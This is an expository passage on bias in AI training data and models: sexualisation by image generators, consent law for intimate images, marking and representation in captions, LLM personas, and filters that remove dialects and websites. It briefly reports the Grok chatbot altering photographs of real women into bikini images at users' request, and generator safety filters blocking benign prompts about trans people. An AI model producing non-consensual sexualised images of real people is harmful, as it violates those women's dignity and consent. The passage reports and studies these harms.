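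Paintings are also difficult to classify. Schuhmann and colleagues added safe-for-work images from WikiArt, an online art collection, to their "drawing" category, but they don't explain how they treated nudes. If they included nudes, the detector may have learned to treat brushwork as a sign of safety, and it could classify a pornographic oil painting as safe. If they left nudes out, a Titian nude might resemble the pornographic photographs more than anything in the safe categories. Neither result would depend much on the painting's artistic value, which matters under *Miller*, or on how people use it.

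Nussbaum gives a real example of a clothed image with a sexualising caption. In 1995 *Playboy* printed pictures of the actress Nicollette Sheridan playing in a celebrity tennis tournament, her skirt flying up to show her underpants, with the caption "Why We Love Tennis". In a sports report the same pictures would show a woman playing tennis, but this caption draws attention to her body instead of the match. LAION's detector receives only the image, so it would give the same score whatever the caption. *Into the LAION's Den* found that filtering by this detector leaves hateful captions in place, and it would miss sexualising captions for the same reason. A program that read the caption and image together might catch this example, because the offence comes from their combination.

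No program could settle the last case from the image and caption alone. A woman takes a nude photograph of herself and sends it to her husband. A repairman copies the file from the husband's phone and posts it on a forum. The two files are identical, so no threshold can separate pictures shared willingly from stolen ones. A developer could remove the stolen picture by removing all nudity, but that would also remove the textbook and perhaps the Titian.

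### Consent and the law

The law already handles that last case by looking at facts outside the picture. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. The image must show sexual conduct or particular uncovered parts of the body, which is an internal feature. For real photographs of adults, the remaining conditions are external:

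- The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The picture is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm or caused it.

For realistic fakes, the Act replaces the condition about privacy with a requirement that the person depicted did not consent to publication. It also exempts good-faith disclosures for medical treatment and teaching, so it does not prohibit the dermatology textbook.

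England and Wales have moved further towards basing the law on consent. A 2015 law made it a crime to disclose private sexual photographs without the subject's consent, but only if the person sharing them meant to cause distress. Since January 2024, sharing an intimate image without the subject's consent has been an offence whatever the motive, even if it was meant as a joke, unless the sharer reasonably believed that the subject had agreed.

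The American Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests. Software can find the copies by comparing file fingerprints, but somebody first has to report that the image was posted without consent. The fingerprint doesn't show whether another copy was posted with permission.

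The removal duty applies to sites and apps that host users' posts, so it probably doesn't cover a research collection of links. In LAION's account of consent, Schuhmann and colleagues write that they followed website owners' instructions to crawlers, but that people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload. Nobody notified them. A person who finds her picture can ask LAION to remove the link or ask the website to delete the file, but neither step deletes copies that developers have already downloaded.

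### Sexualised portrayal without nudity

Models can also learn to sexualise people from pictures that would pass a nudity filter. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) studied models trained on ImageNet's pictures without its labels. One of them, OpenAI's iGPT, completes partial images by predicting the missing pixels. The researchers gave it ordinary portraits cropped below the neck. According to RTInsights' *Time to Clear Out the Sexism in Artificial Intelligence*, iGPT showed 53% of the women in a bikini or low-cut top, and 7% of the men shirtless or in a low-cut top.

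VentureBeat's *Researchers show that computer vision algorithms pretrained on ImageNet exhibit multiple distressing biases* describes a small test of ten portraits with eight completions each, so the percentages rest on 80 pictures. The gap is still too wide to dismiss. Although a picture of a woman in a bikini is harmless by itself, the fault lies in completing so many women's portraits that way when nothing in them suggested it.

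Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, looked for something closer to Nussbaum's denial of feelings. They tested nine CLIP models on standard photographs of ten white women, who had posed with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. They adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, using photographs in place of names, and scored each photograph of an angry woman by how much better it fitted phrases such as "angry woman" than the same phrases without "angry". The effect size was the average score for the shirt photographs minus the average for the bra photographs, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. When the anger was strongly expressed, "angry" usually fitted a woman less well if she was in a bra. The effect was positive in all nine models and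 statistically significant in seven. It was largest in the model trained on LAION-400M, at 1.37, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Sadness showed a similar but less consistent pattern, and happiness mostly showed none. An automatic captioner built on CLIP also used words for emotion less than half as often for the bra photographs.

This comparison is careful, but it included no men and no other eye-catching clothes. Such clothes might also weaken the effect of an angry face on the match, so the experiment doesn't fully separate objectification from a general effect of eye-catching clothing. Wolfe and colleagues found some further evidence when they mapped which parts of the pictures had influenced the match. The maps highlighted only faces for the women in shirts, but faces and chests for the women in bras.

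The researchers also collected ordinary, non-sexual photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives. They compared each photograph's similarity to phrases such as "person to have sex with" with its similarity to job titles. Relative to job titles, photographs of women were significantly more similar to the sexual phrases than photographs of men were in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. Because the measure is the difference between the two similarities, a model could produce the same result merely by associating "surgeon" with men. That would also harm professional women, but it would not be sexualisation.

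Wolfe and colleagues then gave two image generators neutral prompts that stated only a gender and an age from 12 to 18. An automatic detector classed up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of girls as sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. The figure for boys never exceeded 9%. Two researchers also checked 200 of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of 18-year-olds, and both judged more of them sexualised than the detector had. Their criteria included suggestive poses and pictures that cut off the face to show the body, so the detector's figures were more likely to be too low than too high, at least for this sample.

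*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) examined how three image generators from 2022 portrayed people who aren't cisgender. Annotators checked 984 images for nudity, including implied nudity. They found it in 14% of images for prompts with "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American gender identities, and in 12% for prompts about trans people. Both rates were significantly higher than for plain prompts such as "a woman". A nudity detector could find each of these images, but somebody would have to compare the groups to see the disparity.

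The generators' safety filters also made trans people harder to depict in ordinary scenes, without reliably preventing pornographic images. Stable Diffusion blocked some pictures for "Transgender man at a corporate event" but produced graphic images of genitalia for other prompts. DALL·E 2 rejected some requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog, apparently because of the word "stroking".

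All these results come from models released in 2022 or earlier, and there is less evidence about newer generators. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) analysed 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and found that the generators showed women less often than men and portrayed people in stereotyped ways. The results varied by platform and prompt. This suggests that biased portrayal has persisted, but it doesn't establish how often current models sexualise people.

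Generators can also sexualise people at users' request. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis. A detector that looks only for nudity could pass such a picture, just as it would pass a holiday photograph that the woman had posted herself. An ordinary bikini also covers the body parts that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lists, so many of these pictures would fall outside its criminal provisions even though the women never agreed to them.

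## Who is described, and who is left out

Many faults in training data, like the sexualised portraits of women, show up only when groups are compared. These differences come in at least four kinds: frequency (how often members of a group appear), role (what they appear as, such as a doctor or a waiter), agency (how much power to act a description gives them), and marking (whether the description mentions that they belong to the group).

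A group can be well represented in one way and poorly in another. For example, a film might give half its parts to women and cast one of them as a judge, but have men make every decision in the plot.

### Marked and unmarked people

The idea of marking comes from grammar. English plurals usually have an ending that singulars lack, so linguists call the plural "marked". As Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky recount in *Marked Personas* (2023), scholars later applied the term to social groups. In this sense, marking means naming a trait only when it departs from an assumed default, as when people call a man a "male nurse" but a woman a "nurse".

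Imagine two photographs that differ only in the man's skin colour, with these captions:

- "A man is repairing a bicycle."
- "A Black man is repairing a bicycle."

Both captions are accurate and polite, so a filter that checked them individually would keep both. But if describers repeat this pattern thousands of times, a model can learn that "a man" means a white man unless the caption specifies otherwise.

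One marked caption proves little. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) gives the example of a worker who captioned a photograph as a "girls basketball game". The worker may think of basketball as a men's sport, or may just have added a helpful detail. To tell whether there is a default, one has to compare how often describers name each group:

marking rate = captions that name the group / captions that show its members

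The denominator is harder to get, because somebody has to look at the pictures to find the group members whom no caption identifies. With text alone, getting it may be impossible, because there is no picture to check when a story never mentions a character's race.

### Counting people, roles and verbs

To measure how often a group appears, researchers can use the earlier ratio *p*/*q*, the group's share of the corpus divided by its share of the population. To measure role, they compare what share of each group appears in a given job or setting.

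Agency is harder to measure. In one approach, software splits each sentence into who did what to whom, and researchers score each verb by who has the power. The manager has the power in both "the manager hires the islander" and "the islander begs the manager", although the islander is the one acting in the second. Averaging the scores over all the sentences about a group gives a rough measure of its agency. The method can easily go wrong with negation ("never obeys") and irony. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, split captions this way to compare social groups, but didn't score the verbs for power.

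The face-ism index of a photograph is the size of the face divided by the size of the whole visible body. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes evidence that people rate someone as more intelligent, ambitious and dominant when the face takes up more of the picture. Photographs of men typically score higher on the index than photographs of women.

Suppose islanders make up 20% of a region's people, and a collection has 1,000 captioned photographs of the region, each showing one person.

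| Measure | Islanders | Mainlanders |
|---|---|---|
| People shown | 200 | 800 |
| Frequency (*p*/*q*) | 20% / 20% = 1 | 80% / 80% = 1 |
| Role: serving visitors | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) |
| Agency: directing or deciding something | 50 (25%) | 480 (60%) |
| Marking: caption names the group | 150 (75%) | 8 (1%) |

This collection is perfectly balanced by frequency, but the other measures show that islanders mostly carry trays, seldom decide anything, and rarely appear without a label. Adding more photographs of islanders from the same source would raise their frequency without changing these patterns.

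Marking distorts any head count that relies on words. Someone who had only the captions would find 150 people named as islanders and 8 as mainlanders, and might wrongly conclude that 95% of the people were islanders.

### How crowd workers caption photographs

Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions written by paid online workers. Its makers assumed that such captions contain only what the picture shows. One photograph shows a young blonde woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Van Miltenburg points out that two of its five captions say that her boss is scolding or criticizing her. The workers added the roles and the balance of power, which the photograph doesn't show.

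Van Miltenburg tested for marking by searching for captions with a racial word before "baby" and then sorting all 697 pictures whose captions mention a baby. Captions named the race of 5 of the 504 white babies (1%), 3 of the 66 Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the 36 Black babies (11%). The gap is based on very few pictures, though chance alone would rarely produce one so wide. Captions didn't mention race for most of the Black and Asian babies either.

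In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) ran a much larger study of COCO, another popular collection of photographs with five captions each. Crowd workers judged the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in it. Men outnumbered women two to one, and lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 7.5 to one. Only 226 of 15,762 pictures (1.4%) mainly showed a darker-skinned woman.

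These labels also showed that captions are a poor way to count people by gender. Earlier researchers had inferred gender from the words "man" and "woman" in COCO's captions, but that method was right for only 3,591 of the 10,780 pictures that Zhao and colleagues could classify by eye.

Caption writers named the race of people who appeared white 0.03% of the time and of people who appeared Black 0.54% of the time, or 18 times as often. The researchers counted words in one part of COCO and people in another, so these rates assume that both parts have the same mix of people. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race, so caption writers seem to have mentioned whiteness mainly as a contrast.

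Captions might also differ because the photographs do. Sinks and toothbrushes appeared with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, well above the overall ratio. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues covered every person in the pictures with a patch of average colour and paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned one. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, a total of 876 pictures. A program given only the masked pictures could no longer tell the two groups apart.

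The captions still differed. A simple classifier given only the 100 most common words, excluding racial terms, predicted which group a caption described with an AUC of 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Captions of lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive, at 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both differences are small. The matching also did not account for clothes or posture, which the patches hid, so some of the variation in wording may reflect what people were actually wearing or doing.

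The study also tested six captioning systems trained on COCO. The classifier's AUC rose to 0.68 on one system's captions, so their wording differed more between the groups than the wording of the human captions did. Much of the difference was trivial, such as a preference for "road" over "street". Another system used racial or cultural words for 14 pictures, 10 of which had no such words in their human captions. It described some people as Indian or Mexican with no basis in the picture.

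It isn't obvious how to correct the marking. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling caption writers to leave race out, though they cite research in which blind people sometimes wanted it included, and sighted readers can see it in the photograph anyway. Naming everyone's race would also remove the default, but writers would have to guess it from appearance. Van Miltenburg found workers calling dark-skinned people "African-American" wherever the photograph was taken.

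Wang and colleagues used the same labels to check for a worse fault, captions that fail to mention a person at all. The captioning system they tested left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, so there may be no real difference. They did find that, with the size and position of objects held constant, captions were less likely to mention a tie when the main person in the picture was a woman. The human captions also had 178 cases of wording that would not be on a list of slurs but demeans people in context, most often by calling women "girls".

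### Personas written by language models

Cheng and colleagues looked for similar patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 answers covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They looked for words that distinguished each marked group from a default, which they took to be white for race and man for gender.

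If *f* is a word's share of all the words in one group's answers and *g* is its share in the default group's, the basic comparison is the log-odds ratio:

log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) − log(*g* / (1 − *g*))

A positive result means the word is more typical of the marked group. The researchers adjusted the estimate for rare words, divided it by its standard error, and kept words that scored above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. For Asian women, a word had to score above 1.96 in two comparisons, one with the answers for white people and one with those for men.

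The words that passed were nearly all pleasant, and none of the leading ones had a negative tone. Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". "Culture" and "heritage" recurred for several groups but not for white people, whose descriptions mentioned their hair and eyes. A list of known stereotypes worked poorly on the same answers. By that measure, GPT-3.5's white personas were more stereotypically Black than its Black ones, because the list included "tall" and "athletic".

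Cheng and colleagues object to how similar GPT-4's personas are within each group. After they removed explicit references to race and gender, a classifier could still identify a persona's group about 96% of the time. People from different groups do differ, and many Middle Eastern women wear a hijab. But if nearly every member of a group is given the same few traits, the descriptions are inaccurate about most of them, even if each trait is common.

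The experiment measured how the models' descriptions varied with the group named in the prompt. It doesn't show whether the models treat white people as the default when a prompt doesn't mention race, because every prompt named a group, including the prompts for white people, and the researchers had chosen the defaults in advance. Both models are also several generations old. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) has since applied the method to self-descriptions and social media bios written by other models, on the principle that race or gender alone shouldn't change how a model describes someone.

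### Women's ages online

*Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), by a team led by Douglas Guilbeault at Stanford, compared pictures and text on a larger scale. It measured how strongly 2,986 categories of people, such as occupations, were associated with men or women in Google Images and Google News. The two sources broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.5), but the associations were more extreme in the pictures, for male and female categories alike. One reason may be that text can leave gender out, as Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* mentions, while a picture of a doctor has to show a particular person.

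In their later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men in every source. Women were also younger in the sources that gave celebrities' real ages, by an average of 6.5 years in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia.

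Age suits this kind of research because the baseline is factual. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, while Google Images showed the men as older. The team had to compare by industry because the census didn't provide age and gender together for single occupations. The baseline is also less suitable for the celebrities, since IMDb may accurately record an industry that prefers to cast young women. The bias would then be in the casting, though a model could still learn from the result.

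The same link appeared in nine language models. In the 2019 model GPT-2 Large, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. According to Nature Asia, the team also had ChatGPT write 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to grade the résumés, it rated older men above women, which could affect who gets hired.

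According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simplistic filters. A filter seems to have nothing to remove in this case, since a photograph of a 28-year-old woman who works in a bank is accurate and harmless.

### Every person in LAION-400M

All these studies relied on samples or small collections. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in an entire web-scale dataset, which Birhane and colleagues had searched for pornography in 2021. Software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. Three existing models labelled a sample of them by apparent gender and race. The researchers then trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed and used them to label the rest.

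The gender labels are fairly reliable. The racial labels are less reliable, but the two human raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.65) only slightly more than the classifiers agreed with them (kappa 0.64).

About 42% of the people were men and 35% women. White people made up 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and more than half had no clear racial label. The researchers then took 63 words related to crime and checked who appeared in pictures with those words in the caption. They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset:

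change = (share among crime captions / share of the dataset) − 1

Middle Eastern people were 206% more common among the crime captions than in the dataset generally, or about three times as common. Black people were 51% more common, men were 57% more common and white people were 22% less common. These figures measure how often each group appears, but not in what role. A picture with a crime word in its caption could show a suspect, a victim, a police officer or an actor, and a model might learn something different from each.

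Girrbach and colleagues also used the labels to check how closely a model's bias follows its data. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of pictures with that word that showed women, leaving out pictures of both sexes. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the same word with women. A straight line relating the two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on related data, the figure was about 64%.

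The paper reports that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. This figure measures how well the data predicts which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words. It doesn't mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias and the model adds the rest. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the figure would be 100%, even though the model had amplified the bias. The result doesn't extend to race, because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

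Still, it is the best evidence so far that models learn gender associations from ordinary co-occurrence, which removing explicit content would barely change.

### A filter that changes who is in the data

Filters can also change who appears in a dataset even when they don't select for people. Collectors of captioned images usually keep only the pairs whose caption fits the picture well, as scored by CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection, and kept the 30% with the best fit. They then compared each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

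The CLIP filter kept captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" less often than captions with other identity words, much as the C4 blocklist did, although CLIP was not trained to detect offensive language. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, the filter kept pictures of men at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher than pictures of women. Filtering raised the number of pictures of men for every 100 of women from 142 to 164. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group that is already scarce in the data loses a larger share of its examples.

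The pattern also held for languages. English had the highest pass rate, as expected for a model trained on English captions, and less common languages tended to have lower rates. The pattern didn't hold for race, because faces that CLIP grouped with white people made up two thirds of the total but passed less often than those it grouped with Black or Latino people. Faces it grouped with Asian people passed least often.

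These are correlations, so the filter itself may not be biased. Pictures of some groups may come from websites that write better captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour them. (Stock photo agencies, which depend on accurate captions, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of site.) The people are missing from the finished dataset whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy, because a fairer model wouldn't help if the captions were poor.

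### When an omission is a bias, and when it is a protection

Hong and colleagues took the unfiltered collection as their baseline, which isolates the filter's effect without requiring population data. But a group with ten pictures among 12.8 million could have a pass rate of 100% and still be almost absent. Comparing the collection with an outside population avoids that problem but requires choosing which population to use. Darker-skinned people are the main subject of 7% of COCO's labelled pictures. That is far below their share of the world's population, but it may be close to their share of the people photographed by users of Flickr, the photo site the pictures came from.

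The right baseline depends on what the model is for, so the most defensible one is usually the people the model will describe or serve. COCO's imbalance is a bias in a captioning tool for blind people around the world, because the tool is likely to describe some of them and their families less well. The same pictures would be unobjectionable in a study of what Flickr's users photographed. By this standard, leaving out a group is a bias if the model will affect the group's members and their absence is liable to lower their standing.

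Absence can also protect people. Hong and colleagues checked where 400,000 of the pairs came from and found 4,104 from sites classed as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsafe, of which the fit filter kept 1,038. They also point out that people use generators trained on such data to make sexual images of real women and girls without consent. A woman loses nothing if her intimate pictures are missing from the collection. Girrbach and colleagues were cautious for a similar reason. They release their racial and gender labels only on request, under terms of use, and say nobody should use them for surveillance or profiling. A minority that the police already watch closely may not want software to get better at recognizing its members.

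The list of harms that Wang and colleagues took from Katzman and colleagues includes erasing people, which means failing to recognize them or the attributes and objects associated with their group. It also includes denying people the chance to identify themselves, which means assigning them an identity without their consent. A caption that omits a woman's headscarf risks erasure, and one that calls her a Muslim risks assigning her an identity. "A woman in a headscarf" avoids both harms, but such wording won't always be available.

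The two answers can also conflict within one group. A woman who takes her holiday photographs off the web protects her privacy, but if many women from a small community do so, a larger share of the remaining pictures will be ones that other people chose to post. Those pictures can be sexually explicit, as searches of LAION-400M for "Desi" and "Latina" showed. Collecting new photographs with the women's permission would be better for everyone, but it is slow and expensive.

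Whether an omission respects people or harms them often depends on their consent, which is no easier to see in an omission than in a photograph. Suppose two identical collections contain no photographs of islanders' funerals. In one case, the islanders had asked visitors not to publish such pictures, so the omission respects their wishes. In the other, they had posted hundreds, but a filter discarded them because it couldn't read captions in the islanders' language, so the omission erases part of their life. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need a note of what is missing and why, like those some archivists now add to their catalogues.

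## Who does the describing

A group can appear in the data in fair numbers and in varied roles but still have little say in how it is described. An islander's memoir of her childhood and a visitor's article about island childhoods are both about islanders, but only the memoir is by one. If outsiders wrote most of the text about a group, a model may learn their view of it.

The difference matters most when someone asks a model to speak as a member of a group. Some researchers save money by telling a model to answer a survey as a blind person would, instead of paying a hundred blind people to answer it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that the model is likely to imitate what outsiders think blind people are like. A blind man who blogs about immigration has no reason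 to mention his eyesight, so a model can't learn that a blind man wrote the post. The phrase "a blind person" mostly occurs in text about blind people, and sighted people may have written much of it.

### Why naming a group can call up outsiders

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose members of a group write a share *g* of all documents and name the group in a fraction *a* of them, while everyone else names it in a fraction *b* of theirs. Of all the documents that name the group, the share by members is

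*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

Suppose islanders write 2% of all documents and mention islanders in 5% of those, while other people mention islanders in 0.5% of theirs. Islanders then write 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0049), or about 17%, of the documents that mention islanders. Other people write the remaining five in six, even though each of their documents is only a tenth as likely to mention islanders.

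A majority can also be described mostly by other people. In a hypothetical case, if white people write 60% of documents but mention being white in only 0.1% of them, and other people mention white people in 0.5% of theirs, white authors account for about 23% of the mentions. The problem could therefore affect both small groups that others often discuss and large groups that seldom name themselves.

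### Comparing models with members and with outsiders

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also put the questions to four models, telling them to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others asked for opinions on political topics such as immigration, or for judgements such as whether a message was toxic. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each group and each model, and deleted words that named the identity.

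They then turned every answer into an embedding. For each of the model's answers, they measured the distance to the nearest answer by a real member and to the nearest imitation by an outsider. If the imitations were closer on average, by more than chance would explain, they counted the model as more like an outsider. Five other measures, based on things such as shared words, served as checks. With six measures and four models, each question gave 24 comparisons.

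When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of the 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The judgement tasks showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

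One of GPT-4's answers illustrates what is being measured. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person playing that role might well say something similar, but a blind voter has opinions about immigration that are unrelated to pictures.

This example suggests another explanation for the results. The models and the outsiders had been told to play a part, while the members had not, and anyone playing a blind person is tempted to bring up blindness. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the instruction rather than from who wrote the training data. The experiment didn't examine that data.

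Another test replaced labels such as "Black man" with distinctive names such as "Darnell Pierre". The models' answers usually moved closer to those of real Black men and women, except for Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names made less difference for white people. Wang and colleagues expected an improvement because people's names often appear with their writing online. But a name is also less likely than a label to prompt a model to exaggerate the identity, so this result fits both explanations.

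The models' answers also varied less than people's. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the points. The models often wrote that people ignore non-binary people's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", while one human participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't restore the variety, even when it was high enough to make GPT-4 write nonsense.

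All four models date from 2023 or earlier. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* has since tested five models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, and it also found that names reduced stereotyping and brought survey answers closer to those of real people. Interview-style prompts helped too. Self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas remained the most repetitive, and up to 10.5% of those for Hispanic personas weren't in English, even though every prompt was.

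Newer studies still find that models misjudge groups. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that every model it tested did much worse than real people at answering as Bangladeshis of different religions, genders and political affiliations. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), Gemma models reacted strongly to how close a proposed affordable-housing project was, but didn't reproduce how people's reactions varied with home ownership. However, a model can imitate a group poorly without imitating it as an outsider would, so the evidence for that more specific finding still comes from the 2023 models.

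### Who wrote the African-American English in web text

Researchers can also look for outsiders' writing in the training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections for African-American English, which they call African American Language. They used the tweet-trained dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had applied to C4. In most of the collections, the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, it made up 0.0009%.

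Even these low counts include many false matches. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. Among those the dialect model was most certain about, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. (The model may have missed other texts that do use the dialect, so the true total is uncertain.)

The readers also judged who had written the texts. Of the texts that had passed C4's blocklist and did have features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and 70% of those didn't seem to be by a person. About 36% of the total looked machine-made, though some of these may be by real people, since readers in an earlier study had judged 21% of texts by real people to be unnatural or not human. About 15% of the total looked like the work of human outsiders, including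 companies, one of which told its followers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

Native speakers' writing can also misrepresent how they talk. About 12% of the documents in African-American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Many rappers grew up speaking the dialect, but few people talk to their doctor, or to a chatbot, the way a rapper performs. A model may have no sign that a text is a lyric.

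Deas and colleagues report that 24.5% of the texts in the filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are much less reliable than the ones on authorship. The three readers agreed fairly well about whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa 0.62), but barely about what was appropriate (0.19) and no better than chance about stereotypes (−0.02). All three spoke the dialect and had a similar education, so a wider group of speakers might disagree even more.

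Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on text in both dialects. Thirteen were more likely to remove African-American English than White-aligned English. Within African-American English, most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets and lyrics. These transcripts are the most natural examples, but they are rare online, so the researchers think the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

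They call the dialect underrepresented because its share is far below African Americans' share of the US population. Population is a doubtful baseline, because not all African Americans speak the dialect and many who do would write a business website in standard English. It would be more useful to know how much natural text a model needs to understand the dialect's speakers. A model can understand them without replying in the dialect, and the paper mentions a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that didn't use it.

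### Whose websites the filters remove

Dialect is an uncertain sign of who wrote a text, and authors' descriptions of themselves are better evidence where they exist. *AboutMe* paired web pages with the "about" pages of the same sites, covering 10.3 million websites. About three quarters belong to organisations. For individuals, software identified the roles they claimed, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". The researchers then applied ten filters for quality or for English to one page from each site.

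One of these filters was the set of rules DeepMind used for Gopher, which removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. It removed 16% of pages by counsellors but 42% of those by jewellery designers and 38% of those by illustrators. It also removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from sites about women's fashion. The researchers found that the topics filters often removed contained many product lists and pages that had probably relied on pictures.

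A counsellor's website explains anxiety in paragraphs, while a jeweller's shows photographs with a few words under each, so jewellers' pages could disappear more often without anyone being hostile towards jewellers. If they disappear at more than twice the rate of counsellors' pages, more of the remaining text about jewellery will come from customers, journalists and shops.

Differences by region were much smaller under the same rules, from 26% of pages removed for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Some of the language filters assume that a page is in a single language, so they can discard English writing from countries where people mix English with another language. *AboutMe* didn't measure race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would introduce errors.

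Developers later adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and these raters also influence how it describes others. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review who the raters are. One dataset of such ratings, from Peking University, relied on 28 annotators. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to another, OpenAssistant Conversations, but 89% of its annotators were men and their median age was 26. Having more raters doesn't help much if most of them come from one group. To address this, researchers recruited people from 33 underrepresented countries for PRISM, a University of Oxford dataset.

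### One curator's voice

A single describer can influence a large amount of text. The British Museum's *Catalogue of Political and Personal Satires* describes more than 17,000 satirical prints in about two million words. Mary Dorothy George, a British historian, wrote over two thirds of the entries between 1930 and 1954. According to the University of Southampton, where a researcher has studied her writing, she was "squeamish" about the "bums, faeces, and bare breasts" that Georgian artists drew freely. A filter for explicit content would therefore find less in her descriptions than the prints actually show.

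The museum later put lightly edited versions of her entries online, and the Lewis Walpole Library at Yale, which owns many of the same prints, drew on them for its own catalogue. Researchers used software to compare 4,545 of the library's descriptions with 9,330 of George's and found 1,649 similar pairs. In about three quarters of these, the two texts were almost identical. About one in five of the library's records in these pairs didn't mention the British Museum's catalogue, so a reader could easily take them for independent opinions.

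Software that removes only exact duplicates would keep both versions, because they often differ by a word or an abbreviation. George's judgements would then count twice. No one has shown that this catalogue affected any model, but copying of this kind is common on the web and usually much harder to trace.

The library's cataloguers changed some of her wording. In her entries, men are English unless she says otherwise, and marking depends on unstated defaults of this kind. The cataloguers changed "the sportsman" to "the English sportsman". They changed her "cripples and invalids", racing downhill in a print of Bath, to sick and infirm patients on crutches and in wheelchairs. For each change, somebody had to read the old description and notice a problem with it.

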